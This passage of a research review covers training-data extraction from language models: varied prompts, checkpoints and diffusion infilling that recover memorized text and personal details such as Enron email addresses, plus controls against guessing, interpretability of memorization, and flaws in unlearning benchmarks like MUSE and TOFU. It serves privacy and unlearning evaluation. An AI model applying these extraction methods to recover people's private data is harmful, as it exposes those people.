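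*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) counts a passage as extracted if any of several prompts or models reproduces it. It tests five sizes of Pythia on 100,000 sequences from the training data, using only checkpoints saved after the model had seen all the sequences.

The suffix was always the 50 tokens after token 1,024 of a training sequence. The prompt was the text immediately before it and varied in length up to 500 tokens, so it always started more than 500 tokens into the sequence and never included the opening. Pythia still reproduced some of these suffixes, possibly because a document can begin partway through a sequence.

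Longer prompts extracted more data on average, but ten prompt lengths together extracted more than the longest one alone. Some passages appeared only after a shorter prompt, even though the longer prompt contained every word of the shorter one. More and colleagues report that small changes to the prompt extracted over 20% more data. Combining checkpoints extracted up to 1.5 times as much as the best single checkpoint. Varying two factors at once, such as prompt length and model size, extracted two to three times as much as the basic setup. Adding the third factor increased extraction further, but by less.

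Extraction fell sharply when the researchers masked or removed random tokens in the prompt or put random characters in front of it, but these prompts also recovered a few passages that the unaltered prompts had missed.

The same approach worked for personal details such as names and contact information. For 2,000 of these, the researchers cut the text just before the detail and checked whether the detail appeared in the next 100 generated tokens. The best single setup recovered 22%, and combining checkpoints recovered 33%.

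If a new prompt recovers a passage from an unlearned model, that model still holds the passage. Recovering it only from an earlier checkpoint doesn't show whether the later model has lost the passage or holds it as a latent memory. The earlier checkpoint still matters if the aim is to keep people from obtaining the text, because unlearning one version doesn't remove the text from other versions already released.

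Testing many combinations need not take much compute. More and colleagues assume that compute grows in proportion to model size and with the square of prompt length. With total compute fixed, a well-chosen mix of less demanding setups extracted more than using only the largest model and longest prompt.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that later fine-tuning can also raise a model's verbatim recall of books severalfold.

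### Filling gaps in diffusion models

The models discussed so far generate text from left to right, so a prefix is the natural prompt. A diffusion language model instead starts from a text with some tokens hidden and fills them in over several steps, using the visible text on both sides. A tester can therefore hide any part of a passage and prompt the model to restore it.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two diffusion language models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, each on 10,000 texts for five passes through the data. They fine-tuned some versions with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They then took 100-token snippets from those texts, left 50 tokens visible, and checked whether the model restored the other 50 exactly.

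| Visible tokens | LLaDA, all weights | LLaDA, LoRA | Dream, all weights | Dream, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 0.29% | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 0.72% | 0.14% | 0.34% |
| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Random 50 | 0.37% | 0.69% | 0.11% | 0.20% |

In every case, showing both ends recovered at least twice as many snippets as showing the first half. The recovery rates are low, but a prefix-only test would have missed much of what these models could reproduce.

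With random tokens visible, the fully fine-tuned LLaDA filled in 56% of the hidden tokens correctly but restored only 0.37% of the snippets in full. Many of the gaps were short, and ordinary knowledge of English is often enough to guess a missing word between two visible ones. Text at both ends also limits what can go between them, so part of the advantage in the table could come from better guessing.

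The results for personal details are more convincing because Wang and Asokan also tested the models before fine-tuning. They used messages from the Enron email collection and hid only the email address or phone number. LLaDA restored 1.4% of the email addresses and 0.3% of the phone numbers before fine-tuning, and 40.5% and 28.9% afterwards, an increase too large to be explained by guessing.

When the fine-tuned LLaDA was given only the text before an email address, it recovered 16.3% of the addresses, less than half as many. Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model with the same fine-tuning, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text. Its score rose to 49.9% when the researchers drew 16 candidates and picked the one that made the whole text most probable, including the part after the address. So later text can also help with a left-to-right model, when it is used to choose between outputs.

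LLaDA recovered fewer email addresses when it filled in the text in fewer steps, which speeds up generation. Further training on general instructions lowered its recall of email addresses but left its recall of phone numbers mostly unchanged.

The main limitation is that the researchers had to create the memories they tested, because the developers of LLaDA and Dream haven't published the models' original training data. The study therefore doesn't show how much text from that data a tester could recover by filling gaps.

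### Telling recall from guessing

The main objection to all these experiments is that a more helpful prompt makes it easier for a model to produce the text without recalling it. The prompt may contain the answer or give enough clues for the model to compose a likely continuation.

In an extreme example of this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*) gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct 3,000 sequences from its training data and asked it to repeat each one. It did so reliably, but it repeated 3,000 sequences it had not been trained on at the same rate, because it only had to copy the prompt.

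A less obvious way to change the prompt is to search for one that makes the model output a chosen sentence. An earlier study treated success as evidence of memorization if the prompt was shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and then a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this test can't show that it did, because it also works on a sentence the model could not have memorized.

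This weakens one of More and colleagues' arguments. They cite the study that introduced this search method to explain why trying more prompts doesn't eventually make every sentence extractable. Their own prompts are much safer because they use the text before the suffix, sometimes shortened or damaged, and weren't found by searching for wording that would produce the suffix. Even so, the best of many attempts on a training passage should be compared with the best of as many attempts on an unseen passage.

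The objection also applies to some of the suffixes that passed only with a retrieved document. Satvaty and colleagues print four examples. The Keats poem is a plausible case of recall. Another suffix repeats forum post sentences that are already in the prefix. A third continues a numbered list of objects in a PDF file, from 7 to 8 to 9. The fourth continues a worked answer to a school maths problem, which the model could partly have calculated. Without a comparison on unseen web pages, it is unclear how many of the newly extractable suffixes were memorized.

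#### Unseen texts and matched prompts

One control is to run the test on similar texts that the model has never seen. Hayes and colleagues did this for Pythia 2.8B by comparing Enron emails from its training data with unseen emails from a 2007 spam-filtering collection. They counted an email as generated if repeated sampling had at least a 10% chance of producing it. Even with very many samples, the model generated less than 1% of the unseen emails, compared with over 5% of the training emails. The rate for unseen emails was effectively zero until they allowed more than 50,000 samples per email. The comparison is imperfect because office email may be more or less predictable than the messages in a spam collection.

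Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. The tester scores a candidate passage and N unseen passages of the same kind, then calculates

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

A small value means that almost no unseen passage scores as well as the candidate. The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate in advance and claims memorization only if the value is no higher than that rate. With 999 unseen passages and a rate of 1%, the candidate must score higher than the tenth-best unseen passage. With only 50 unseen passages, the smallest possible value is 1/51, or about 2%, so no candidate could pass at a rate of 1%.

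The prompts for the candidates and the unseen passages have to match too. If the tester puts a document before each candidate's prefix, the unseen passages need documents chosen in the same way. If the tester tries ten prompts and keeps the best score, the unseen passages need ten prompts as well. Anything that makes text easier to produce, whether or not the model memorized it, then raises both sets of scores and therefore the threshold. This is why the test would correctly not identify the repeated sequences as memorized.

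A comparison with unseen text is especially important for short suffixes. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.5% of 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also about 1.8% of those from unseen articles. Guessing therefore accounts for about a quarter of the apparent recall.

For longer suffixes, the control can detect memorization that ordinary extraction tests miss. Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with similar unseen books, and their probability thresholds for counting a 50-token suffix as memorized were between 10^-27 and 10^-21. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 29% to 38%, compared with 87% for the usual 0.1% threshold. A score above the threshold is evidence that the model memorized the passage, even if the probability is too low for anyone to obtain the passage by sampling.

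Suppose unlearning lowers a suffix's probability from 10% to 10^-10. Extracting the text with that prompt is no longer practical, but the text may still be billions of times more probable than comparable unseen text. The developer could fairly claim to have blocked extraction with that prompt, but not to have removed the text. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage extractable only if it scores above the threshold and a realistic number of attempts is almost certain to produce it.

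The test limits false positives but not false negatives, so a passage that falls below the threshold could still be in the model. The limit also applies to each passage separately, so at a 1% false-positive rate, a tester who checks 10,000 unseen passages should expect about 100 false alarms. The result is reliable only if the two sets of texts are well matched. Newly published text is a natural choice, but it may quote older work or differ from it in style.

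#### A model that never saw the passage

Another control avoids the matching problem by testing the same passage and prompt on a model trained without the passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete when given the first half. They removed every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences.

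Most of these completions came from near-copies and shorter overlapping pieces left in the training data, or from simple patterns such as counting, so they weren't evidence that the model could guess long, unusual passages. When the researchers used a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the model could still complete only about 1% of the sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the removal experiment with OLMo-2-1B and notes that many of the texts the original model completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

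The right comparison model depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a model could have guessed a passage, testers should use a comparison model whose training data excludes both exact copies and near-copies of it. Otherwise, the comparison model may recite the passage from a near-copy, and the tester will mistake recall for guessing. For judging unlearning, the right comparison is the reference model retrained on the retain set, including any near-copies in that set.

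Liu and colleagues also built fine-tuning datasets that contained no long run of words from a chosen text but still taught a model to complete it. A developer who checks training data only for long matches could conclude that the model never saw a passage, even though the data had in effect taught it the whole text in pieces.

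## Evidence from inside the model

Changing the prompt can show that a model has stored a passage, but not how the model produces it. Researchers who have the weights can also change the computation partway through and check whether the model still recites the text.

### Layers, heads and hidden states

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. The 8B model in the planted-book experiments has 32. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the hidden state of the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token.

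Each layer has a set of attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's hidden state separately. For each token, a head weights that token and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1. It then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current token's hidden state. Researchers usually number layers and heads from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.

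### Attention sinks and the offset effect

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studies how models can process very long texts with limited memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens, the obvious method, failed badly. With the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158. With the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

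One explanation is that an attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the spare weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The first tokens are a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to them. Tokens that collect attention this way are called attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, heads in all but the first two layers gave the first token a large share of the weight.

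Xu and colleagues cite attention sinks to support their idea that the opening of a sequence serves as an anchor. During training, the opening words were always in the positions that draw the most attention, but a prefix taken from offset 128 puts different words in those positions.

This remains a hypothesis because Xu and colleagues didn't measure attention in their models, and changed it only by masking the beginning-of-document token. The line-break result also counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. If almost any token can serve as a sink, a prefix from offset 128 also has a working sink. If the sink's content doesn't matter, the model can't use the sink to identify the book. For the opening to work as an anchor, later tokens must also use its content.

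Researchers disagree about what sinks do. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one account in which the sink is a null position for heads with nothing useful to read, and another in which the model uses it to store information for later. The second account fits the anchor idea better, but in a left-to-right model the first token's hidden state can't contain anything about the words after it, so an anchor would probably have to involve several of the opening tokens.

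The same paper describes a design that could help test the hypothesis, a gate that lets a head output nothing and so removes the need for a sink. If a model with such gates had no sinks but still showed the offset effect after training on planted books, sinks could not be the cause. How developers pack documents may matter too. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that context length, model depth and data packing all influence sinks. Each planted sequence filled a whole context window, whereas developers often pack several documents into one window.

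### Swapping hidden states

Huang and colleagues directly tested which parts of a prompt a recited token depends on. They ran a model on a prompt that triggers recitation and replaced one hidden state with the one from the same layer and position when the model read random text. If the next token changed, it depended on the original hidden state. They repeated this for every prompt token and layer, using 50 sequences they had injected into Pythia 160M. They found similar results for 50 sequences that Pythia 6.9B had memorized during ordinary training.

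Many recited tokens did not depend on the prompt in this sense, and the share of tokens that depended on it fell as the recitation went on. Some tokens depended on nearby grammar instead. For example, a closing bracket depended on its opening bracket, and a direct object depended on its verb. In sequences without a clear structure, recited tokens depended more on rare tokens in the prompt.

The main example in the Stanford AI Lab post is the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. The prompt runs from "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley" to "perfectly normal," and the model adds "thank you very much". According to the post, "thank" depends on the hidden state of "Dursley" at layer 9. By that layer, the hidden state may represent something more general than the name, such as characters from *Harry Potter*. The last word, "much", depends only on "thank" and "very", which the model has just written, so ordinary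 English is enough to finish the phrase.

If a general feature triggers the recall, other wording should trigger it too. Huang and colleagues gave Pythia 6.9B altered versions of the sentence, each cut off just before "perfectly normal".

| Change to the prompt | Continuation |
|---|---|
| "Mrs. and Mr. Dursley" | Original text |
| "The Dursley family", who "were pleased to declare" | Original text |
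| "Mr and Mrs Slytherin", at number twenty-one | Original text |
| "Mr and Mrs Weasley", "residing at four Privet Drive" | Original text |
| "Mr and Mrs Weasley", original address | "expecting their first child" |
| "Mr and Mrs Kingsley", original address | "the proud parents of a bouncing baby boy" |
| "glad" instead of "proud" | "only too delighted to have the young man staying with them" |

The number of matching words doesn't predict whether the model recites the passage. Changing only "proud" to "glad" stopped the recitation, while the Slytherin version, with a different name and house number, still triggered it. Huang and colleagues report that related replacements were more likely than random ones to preserve the recitation, but didn't always do so. The original sentence is an unusually favourable example because people often quote and parody it, so some of the altered versions may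 resemble text in the training data.

Because the swapping test replaces one hidden state at a time, it can miss information that several hidden states share. A token that no single swap changes may still depend on the prompt as a whole. The results show that no single hidden state in the prompt holds the entire passage, but they don't show that the later tokens come from general language ability alone.

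### Comparing models with and without the passage

A second experiment compares copies of Pythia 160M trained with and without the injected sequences. The control model, trained without the sequences, correctly predicted about a quarter of roughly 2,000 recited tokens, so predicting those tokens required no memory of the passage.

Huang and colleagues copied hidden states from the model that had memorized the sequences into the control model. Copying from the last layer made the control model produce the next memorized token 85% of the time, which confirmed that the two models' hidden states were compatible. But copying almost never made it produce four memorized tokens in a row, so no single hidden state contained even a short phrase.

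They then copied only the input to an attention or MLP component and let the control model's own weights compute the output. In most layers, this worked in more than half of the cases where copying the component's output had worked. The control model was not trained on the passage, so recitation relies partly on general-purpose computation. The share was only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention heads in layers 1 and 4, which suggests that these components store more of the passage-specific information.

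Huang and colleagues also trained models in which only some of the weights could change. When a sequence appeared once every 10,000 examples, a model with frozen attention heads still learned to recite about 40 tokens on average, around 80% as many as a fully trainable model. With the MLPs frozen instead, the model could not memorize the sequences. This suggests that MLPs store most of the memorized text, although they contain about twice as many weights as the attention heads in these models.

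### The search for a memorization head

Earlier in 2024, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues had found signs of a more specific location (*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*). They studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and compared 442 paragraphs it could recite with 12,422 it could not. For each paragraph, they calculated how strongly the loss responded to changes in each weight. The memorized paragraphs had larger responses than the others in the lower layers, and head 2 in layer 1 stood out.

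This head gave most of its attention to rare words. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with that token's frequency in the collection. Changing a rare word in the prompt could also disrupt recitation. In one paragraph, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, made the model diverge after 5 of the 50 tokens it had previously recited. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest.

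To test where memorization was located, they trained the model to stop reciting paragraphs while changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest responses. This removed more recitation and did less damage to other outputs than changing all the weights, whereas changing a random 0.1% didn't work. The selected weights weren't all in one head, and the paper describes memorization as spread across several layers. Huang and colleagues later found that changing the prompt can bring back text after this kind of training.

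Eichin and colleagues looked for a similar head in larger models. When they set the weights of head 0 in layer 0 of Pythia 1B to zero, the model could recite only 6 of 64 memorized passages. Its loss on other passages rose by about 0.25, a perplexity increase of about 28%. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, but it tested one head at a time in only three attention layers, so it could have missed a head elsewhere or a group of heads that work together.

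The researchers had more success with individual weights. Setting 0.002% of Pythia 1B's weights outside the input embeddings to zero stopped all 64 recitations, with only a modest effect on other text. This approach also worked in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the researchers chose the weights using the same 64 passages on which they tested the result, and they used only one prefix for each. It is unclear whether the passages were gone or the model just could no longer recite them from those prefixes.

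### Removing many heads at once

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (October 2026), Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro looked for heads that a model could do without on an ordinary language task, rather than heads involved in memorization. They then switched those heads off and checked the effect on recitation.

The software learned an on/off setting for each attention head while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The goal was to switch off as many heads as possible without raising perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows how many sequences each model could still recite, with 32-token prefixes and suffixes. The random results are averages over five runs that removed the same number of heads.

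| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads kept | 471 of 1,200 | 628 of 1,024 | 650 of 1,024 |
| Recited before | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Recited after | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Recited after random removal | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
| Perplexity before | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity after | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| Perplexity after random removal | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |

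Recitation fell by 83–91%, while perplexity improved slightly. Random removal cut recitation by a similar amount but badly damaged the models, so a drop in recitation alone is weak evidence that a method targets memorization.

The researchers also used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, to choose which heads to remove. This removed fewer heads and reduced recitation less. GPT-2-XL went from reciting 5,540 sequences to reciting 1,133, and its accuracy on LAMBADA stayed at about 61%. The two tests selected different sets of heads, which is evidence that no single small group of heads is responsible for recitation.

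How much pruning harms other abilities is mostly unknown, because the paper reports each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to choose its heads. A model without 61% of its heads may do well on Wikipedia text because the remaining heads suit it, but still do badly at recalling facts or using a long document. The random-removal results for GPT-2-XL need checking, because the recitation counts are identical in the WikiText and LAMBADA experiments even though the number of removed heads differs.

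The fall in recitation may also overstate how much the model lost. Before pruning, Pythia 2.8B's top choice for the next token in a memorized sequence was typically about 6,600 times as probable as its second choice. Afterwards it was about 37 times as probable, still a clear preference. The pruned model still recited about 14% of the 32-token suffixes, which is the share we would expect from a model that got 94% of the tokens right if its errors were independent.

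Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro don't call their method unlearning, since the weights stay the same and anyone who has them can switch the heads back on. They also tested only greedy decoding.

### One location or many

The best evidence that memorized text has a removable location is that very small changes can stop recitation. In Pythia 1B, changing one head or a tiny fraction of the weights was enough. But a part of the model can be necessary for recitation without storing the text. A head that affects nearly all of 64 unrelated passages more likely performs a step needed to recite any of them, such as recognizing rare words, than stores the passages. The location also differs between studies. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites work by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation, whereas Stoehr and colleagues found the strongest signs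 of memorization in the lower layers.

The main evidence that general language ability contributes to verbatim recall comes from experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which a model that had never seen a passage could perform much of the computation needed to recite it. General ability can't be the whole explanation, because that model predicted only about a quarter of the tokens by itself. The rest required something that a second model, which had been trained on the passage, had learned from it.

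Memorized information may be separable from general abilities even if it has no single location in the model. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) examines how sharply the loss changes as the weights move in different directions. Each memorized example has its own sensitive directions, which largely average out across examples, while the directions that support general abilities matter moderately for many texts. The paper places tasks on a continuum between memorization and reasoning, so any separation is likely to be partial.

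Developers might also choose during training where a model stores memorized text, so that they can remove it later. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a method that directs the memorization of repeated text into chosen neurons (the paper is not about attention sinks). In a test on short stories, the model without those neurons did about as well on new stories as a normally trained model. But removing them raised its loss on the repeated stories to only about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them, so some memory probably remained elsewhere.

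The evidence suggests that models trained in the usual way store passage-specific information across many weights and use it through general-purpose mechanisms. Disabling some of these mechanisms can stop a model from reciting a passage while leaving most of the information in place.

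## Unlearning benchmarks and where they take their prompts

Unlearning, like disabling part of a model, can stop the model from reciting a text while leaving most of the information in place. A benchmark can detect this only if it prompts for the text in more than one way. MUSE and TOFU, two of the most popular unlearning benchmarks, test each example from a single starting point.

### How MUSE tests verbatim recall

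Lee and colleagues built MUSE from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter novels. For each source, they took a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on the texts and fine-tuned two copies of it. They fine-tuned one copy on both the forget set and the retain set, and used it as the original model to which they applied eight unlearning methods. They fine-tuned the other on only the retain set and used it as the retrained reference model. For the novels, the retain set is articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki.

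The verbatim test, VerbMem, uses this formula:

VerbMem = (1/N) × Σ ROUGE-L(f(x[1…l]), x[l+1…])

Here x is a passage from the forget set, N is the number of passages, and f(x[1…l]) is the text that the model generates when given the first l tokens. ROUGE-L compares this output with the rest of the passage, and VerbMem is the average score over all passages, on a scale from 0 to 100. MUSE uses the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which combines the matching share of the true text with the matching share of the output. The benchmark's software, *muse bench*, generates at most 128 tokens by default. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for running several unlearning benchmarks, has the same limit.

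The MUSE paper doesn't give a value for l or explain how the researchers cut the test passages from the books and articles. They cut the texts into 2,048-token excerpts to write questions about them, and timed the unlearning methods on inputs of the same length. If they also trained on pieces of that length, the 1.1 million tokens in the Books forget set would fill about 540 training sequences, and a test passage could begin at the start of a sequence or deep inside it.

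The original model scored 99.8 on Books, which suggests that the passages began at or near the start of a training sequence. Xu and colleagues trained a 1B model on only 10,000 Gutenberg sequences, 80 times each, and its verbatim recall still almost vanished at larger offsets. If fine-tuning on the novels had a similar effect, prompts from arbitrary places would probably not have produced a near-perfect score. But Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model that had already learned English, so its recall may have depended less on the starting point.

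On News, the original model scored only 58.4, so it failed to recite much of the text even before unlearning. *Unilogit* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, counts 3,554 passages in the full News forget set. That set has 3.3 million tokens, so the average passage is about 930 tokens long, and a 128-token continuation covers about a seventh of it.

### What the MUSE scores show

The table gives some of the Books results from Lee and colleagues. The last two columns are ROUGE scores for short answers to questions.

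| Model | Verbatim score | Questions about the novels | Questions about the fan wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the forget set less probable. The resulting model has a verbatim score of 0.0, below the 14.3 of the reference model, which was never trained on the novels. A score of 0 means the model no longer writes ordinary English. It also failed every question about the fan wiki, which it was supposed to retain.

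The method called Who's Harry Potter makes a copy of the original model and trains it further on the novels. It then lowers the probability of any token that the extra training made more likely:

p(unlearned) = p(original) − α × (p(reinforced) − p(original))

For Books, Lee and colleagues set α to 256. If the original model gives the next word of the novel a probability of 99.0% and the reinforced copy gives it 99.4%, the formula produces a negative number, so the model will pick a different word. This works well against recitation, lowering the verbatim score to 18.0, but the model answered questions about the novels almost as well as before. The method also leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can leave out the correction.

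Even the remaining 3.7-point gap between this model and the reference model could hide perfect recitation of about 4 passages in 100. The benchmark's software can also report the highest score, which would reveal a single complete recitation.

MUSE also includes a loss-based test, which measures how well the loss separates the forget set from similar unseen text and compares the result with that of the reference model. A value of 0 means that the loss separates the two sets of text equally well in both models, and a negative value means that the forget set is still unusually easy to predict. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on the retain set had a verbatim score of 16.0 on Books, near the reference model's 14.3. But it scored −40.2 on the loss test, compared with −57.5 for the original model, so most of the statistical trace remained.

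The more recent *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer mismatch for SimNPO, a method related to gradient ascent. One version scored 13.1 on the verbatim test for Books, slightly below the reference model's 14.4, which alone would suggest that it had forgotten the novels. But it could still answer questions about them almost as well as before unlearning, scoring 46.9 compared with 47.1 before and 30.3 for the reference model.

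### TOFU and newer tests

TOFU uses invented people instead of published texts. As Zare Zade and colleagues describe it, the benchmark has 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere.

TOFU prompts the model with a question, and the model has to produce the answer from its first word. The benchmark therefore tests recall after one fixed cue. It doesn't test whether the model can continue from the middle of an answer, and the answers are too short to test large offsets.

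Word overlap is also a poor test of whether a model knows a fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, asked a model which language a particular author usually writes in. Before unlearning, it gave the stored answer, which ends "in English to reach a global audience". Afterwards it replied "She mainly writes in English." The ROUGE-L score fell from 1.00 to 0.20, although both replies give the same fact. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model forgot the fact, though the second reply doesn't prove that it remembered, since English is an easy guess.

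Li and colleagues attribute such paraphrases to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others, and the increase tends to go to answers that were already likely. Lowering the probability of a book passage could likewise make near-copies of it more likely.

*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) includes synthetic short novels along with real and invented biographies. The synthetic novels have no older copies on the web, which removes one source of uncertainty about a model's exposure to the text.

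*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses a measure called exact memorization. The tester gives the model the true text up to some point, checks whether its top choice for the next token is right, and repeats this along the passage. A wrong prediction doesn't affect the next one, because the tester always supplies the correct text. The measure covers every position in a passage, but the context always begins at the same place. For WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous knowledge, the model predicts 128 tokens after a 1,024-token prompt.

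The table compares these tests with two tests of ordinary recall.

| Test | Where the prompt starts | Prompt length | Text scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, verbatim test | Start of the passage | l tokens | Up to 128 generated tokens |
| TOFU | Start of the question | The whole question | The answer |
| Exact memorization, MUSE | Start of the passage | Grows token by token | Nearly every token of the continuation |
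| Exact memorization, WMDP | One place per passage | 1,024 tokens | The next 128 tokens |
| *Apertus*, main recall test | Start of the training sequence | 50 to 5,000 tokens | 500 generated tokens |
| Planted books | 0 to 2,048 tokens into the sequence | 50 to 5,000 tokens | Usually 500 generated tokens |

None of the unlearning tests in the table deliberately varies where in the text its prompts start. MUSE's questions cover more of the text than its verbatim test does, because GPT-4 wrote each one from a randomly chosen excerpt. But they test for facts, and a model can answer questions about a chapter without being able to recite it.

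### When a test wrongly reports removal

A model can pass an unlearning test while still remembering the text, if the test's prompts fail to elicit it. In the planted-book experiments, a model could recite a passage when prompted with the opening of a sequence, but not when the prompt began 128 tokens further in. That model would have passed a test that used only the later prompt, even though it had unlearned nothing.

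The test can also use the same prompts as the unlearning method. Gradient ascent takes each sequence in the forget set and lowers the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If MUSE then prompts with the start of the same sequence, it tests the model in the context where training lowered those probabilities. A prompt that begins 128 tokens later gives the model a context it didn't see during unlearning, and Huang and colleagues found that changing the prompt can bring back text after such training.

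A tester needs prompts from both the opening of a text and further inside it. Opening prompts are the best for reaching the text in an ordinary model, but they may also be the ones that unlearning suppresses most. Prompts from further inside avoid the context that unlearning trained on, but they may fail to trigger recall in any model.

#### A model that would pass without unlearning

In their displacement experiment, for example, Xu and colleagues put different text before each copy of a passage. After 256 exposures, their 8B model had a ROUGE-L score of 0.183 on the displaced passages, close to the score of about 0.18 for unrelated text. A tester who relied on ROUGE-L would conclude that the passages were gone, although nobody had tried to remove them.

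Perplexity gives a different result, which is easier to see in bits. The number of bits per token is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. If a model's prediction is split between two equally likely tokens, its perplexity is 2 and specifying the right token takes 1 bit. A 500-token suffix at that perplexity takes 500 bits.

| Passages tested in the 8B models | ROUGE-L | Perplexity | Bits per token | Bits per 500-token suffix |
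|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced, 256 exposures | 0.183 | 3.53 | 1.82 | 910 |
| Displaced, 1 exposure | 0.176 | 82.2 | 6.36 | 3,181 |
| Ordinary, 1 exposure | 0.185 | 16.1 | 4.01 | 2,004 |
| Ordinary, 128 exposures | 0.965 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 9 |

Compared with displaced passages that the model saw once, 256 exposures saved 4.54 bits per token, or about 2,270 bits per suffix. But the perplexity of 82.2 is unusually high for an 8B model. If the researchers averaged the perplexities of individual passages, a few very badly predicted passages could have inflated both the perplexity and the savings in bits calculated from it.

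The ordinary model's perplexity of 16.1 after one exposure is a safer baseline. With it, the saving is 2.19 bits per token, or about 1,090 bits per suffix, so the model gave the true suffix about 10^329 times the probability of a typical suffix from a passage seen once. The exact figure isn't reliable because the baseline comes from a different model and different parts of the books, but no plausible correction would bring the saving near zero. The displaced model was also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, which would make the true saving larger.

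The ROUGE-L result correctly supports the conclusion that the model won't recite the passage from this prompt, since the suffix takes 910 bits to specify and the chance of sampling all of it is about 1 in 10^274. It doesn't establish that the passage has left no trace in the model.

### When a test wrongly reports failure

The opposite error occurs when a model completes a passage it could have completed without training on the forget set. When Liu and colleagues removed exact copies of sequences from the training data and retrained their models, the new models still completed about 40% of those sequences. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, that was roughly 60,000 of 151,598 sequences, each the first 50 tokens of a web document.

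If a developer had been asked to remove those sequences, retraining without the exact copies would have been the most thorough response available. The retrained model would still have failed on two sequences in five in an unlearning test that counts every completion as a failure. The strictest filter cut the completion rate to about 1% by removing any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target.

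The matching experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* produced an even higher rate. The researchers looked for training documents where OLMo-2-1B could produce the second 25 tokens from the first 25. They chose 1,000 of these 50-token sequences, removed every exact copy from the data and retrained the model on 210 billion tokens. The new model completed 74.4% of the sequences, according to the main text (the appendix gives only "above 60%").

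The original model didn't complete all 1,000 sequences at every checkpoint either, and its completion rate was highest at the checkpoint the researchers used to choose them. Passages chosen because a model recites them at one checkpoint will include some that it recites only occasionally, so part of a small drop in recall after unlearning may come from this selection. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing passages with one checkpoint or prompt and measuring recall before unlearning with another.

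Neither rate applies directly to novels. Both studies took sequences from the beginnings of web documents, where licences and other boilerplate are common, and tested only 25 tokens of output. A model is much less likely to guess a page of fiction. The reference model's score of 14.3 on MUSE Books is no evidence that it could recite the novels.

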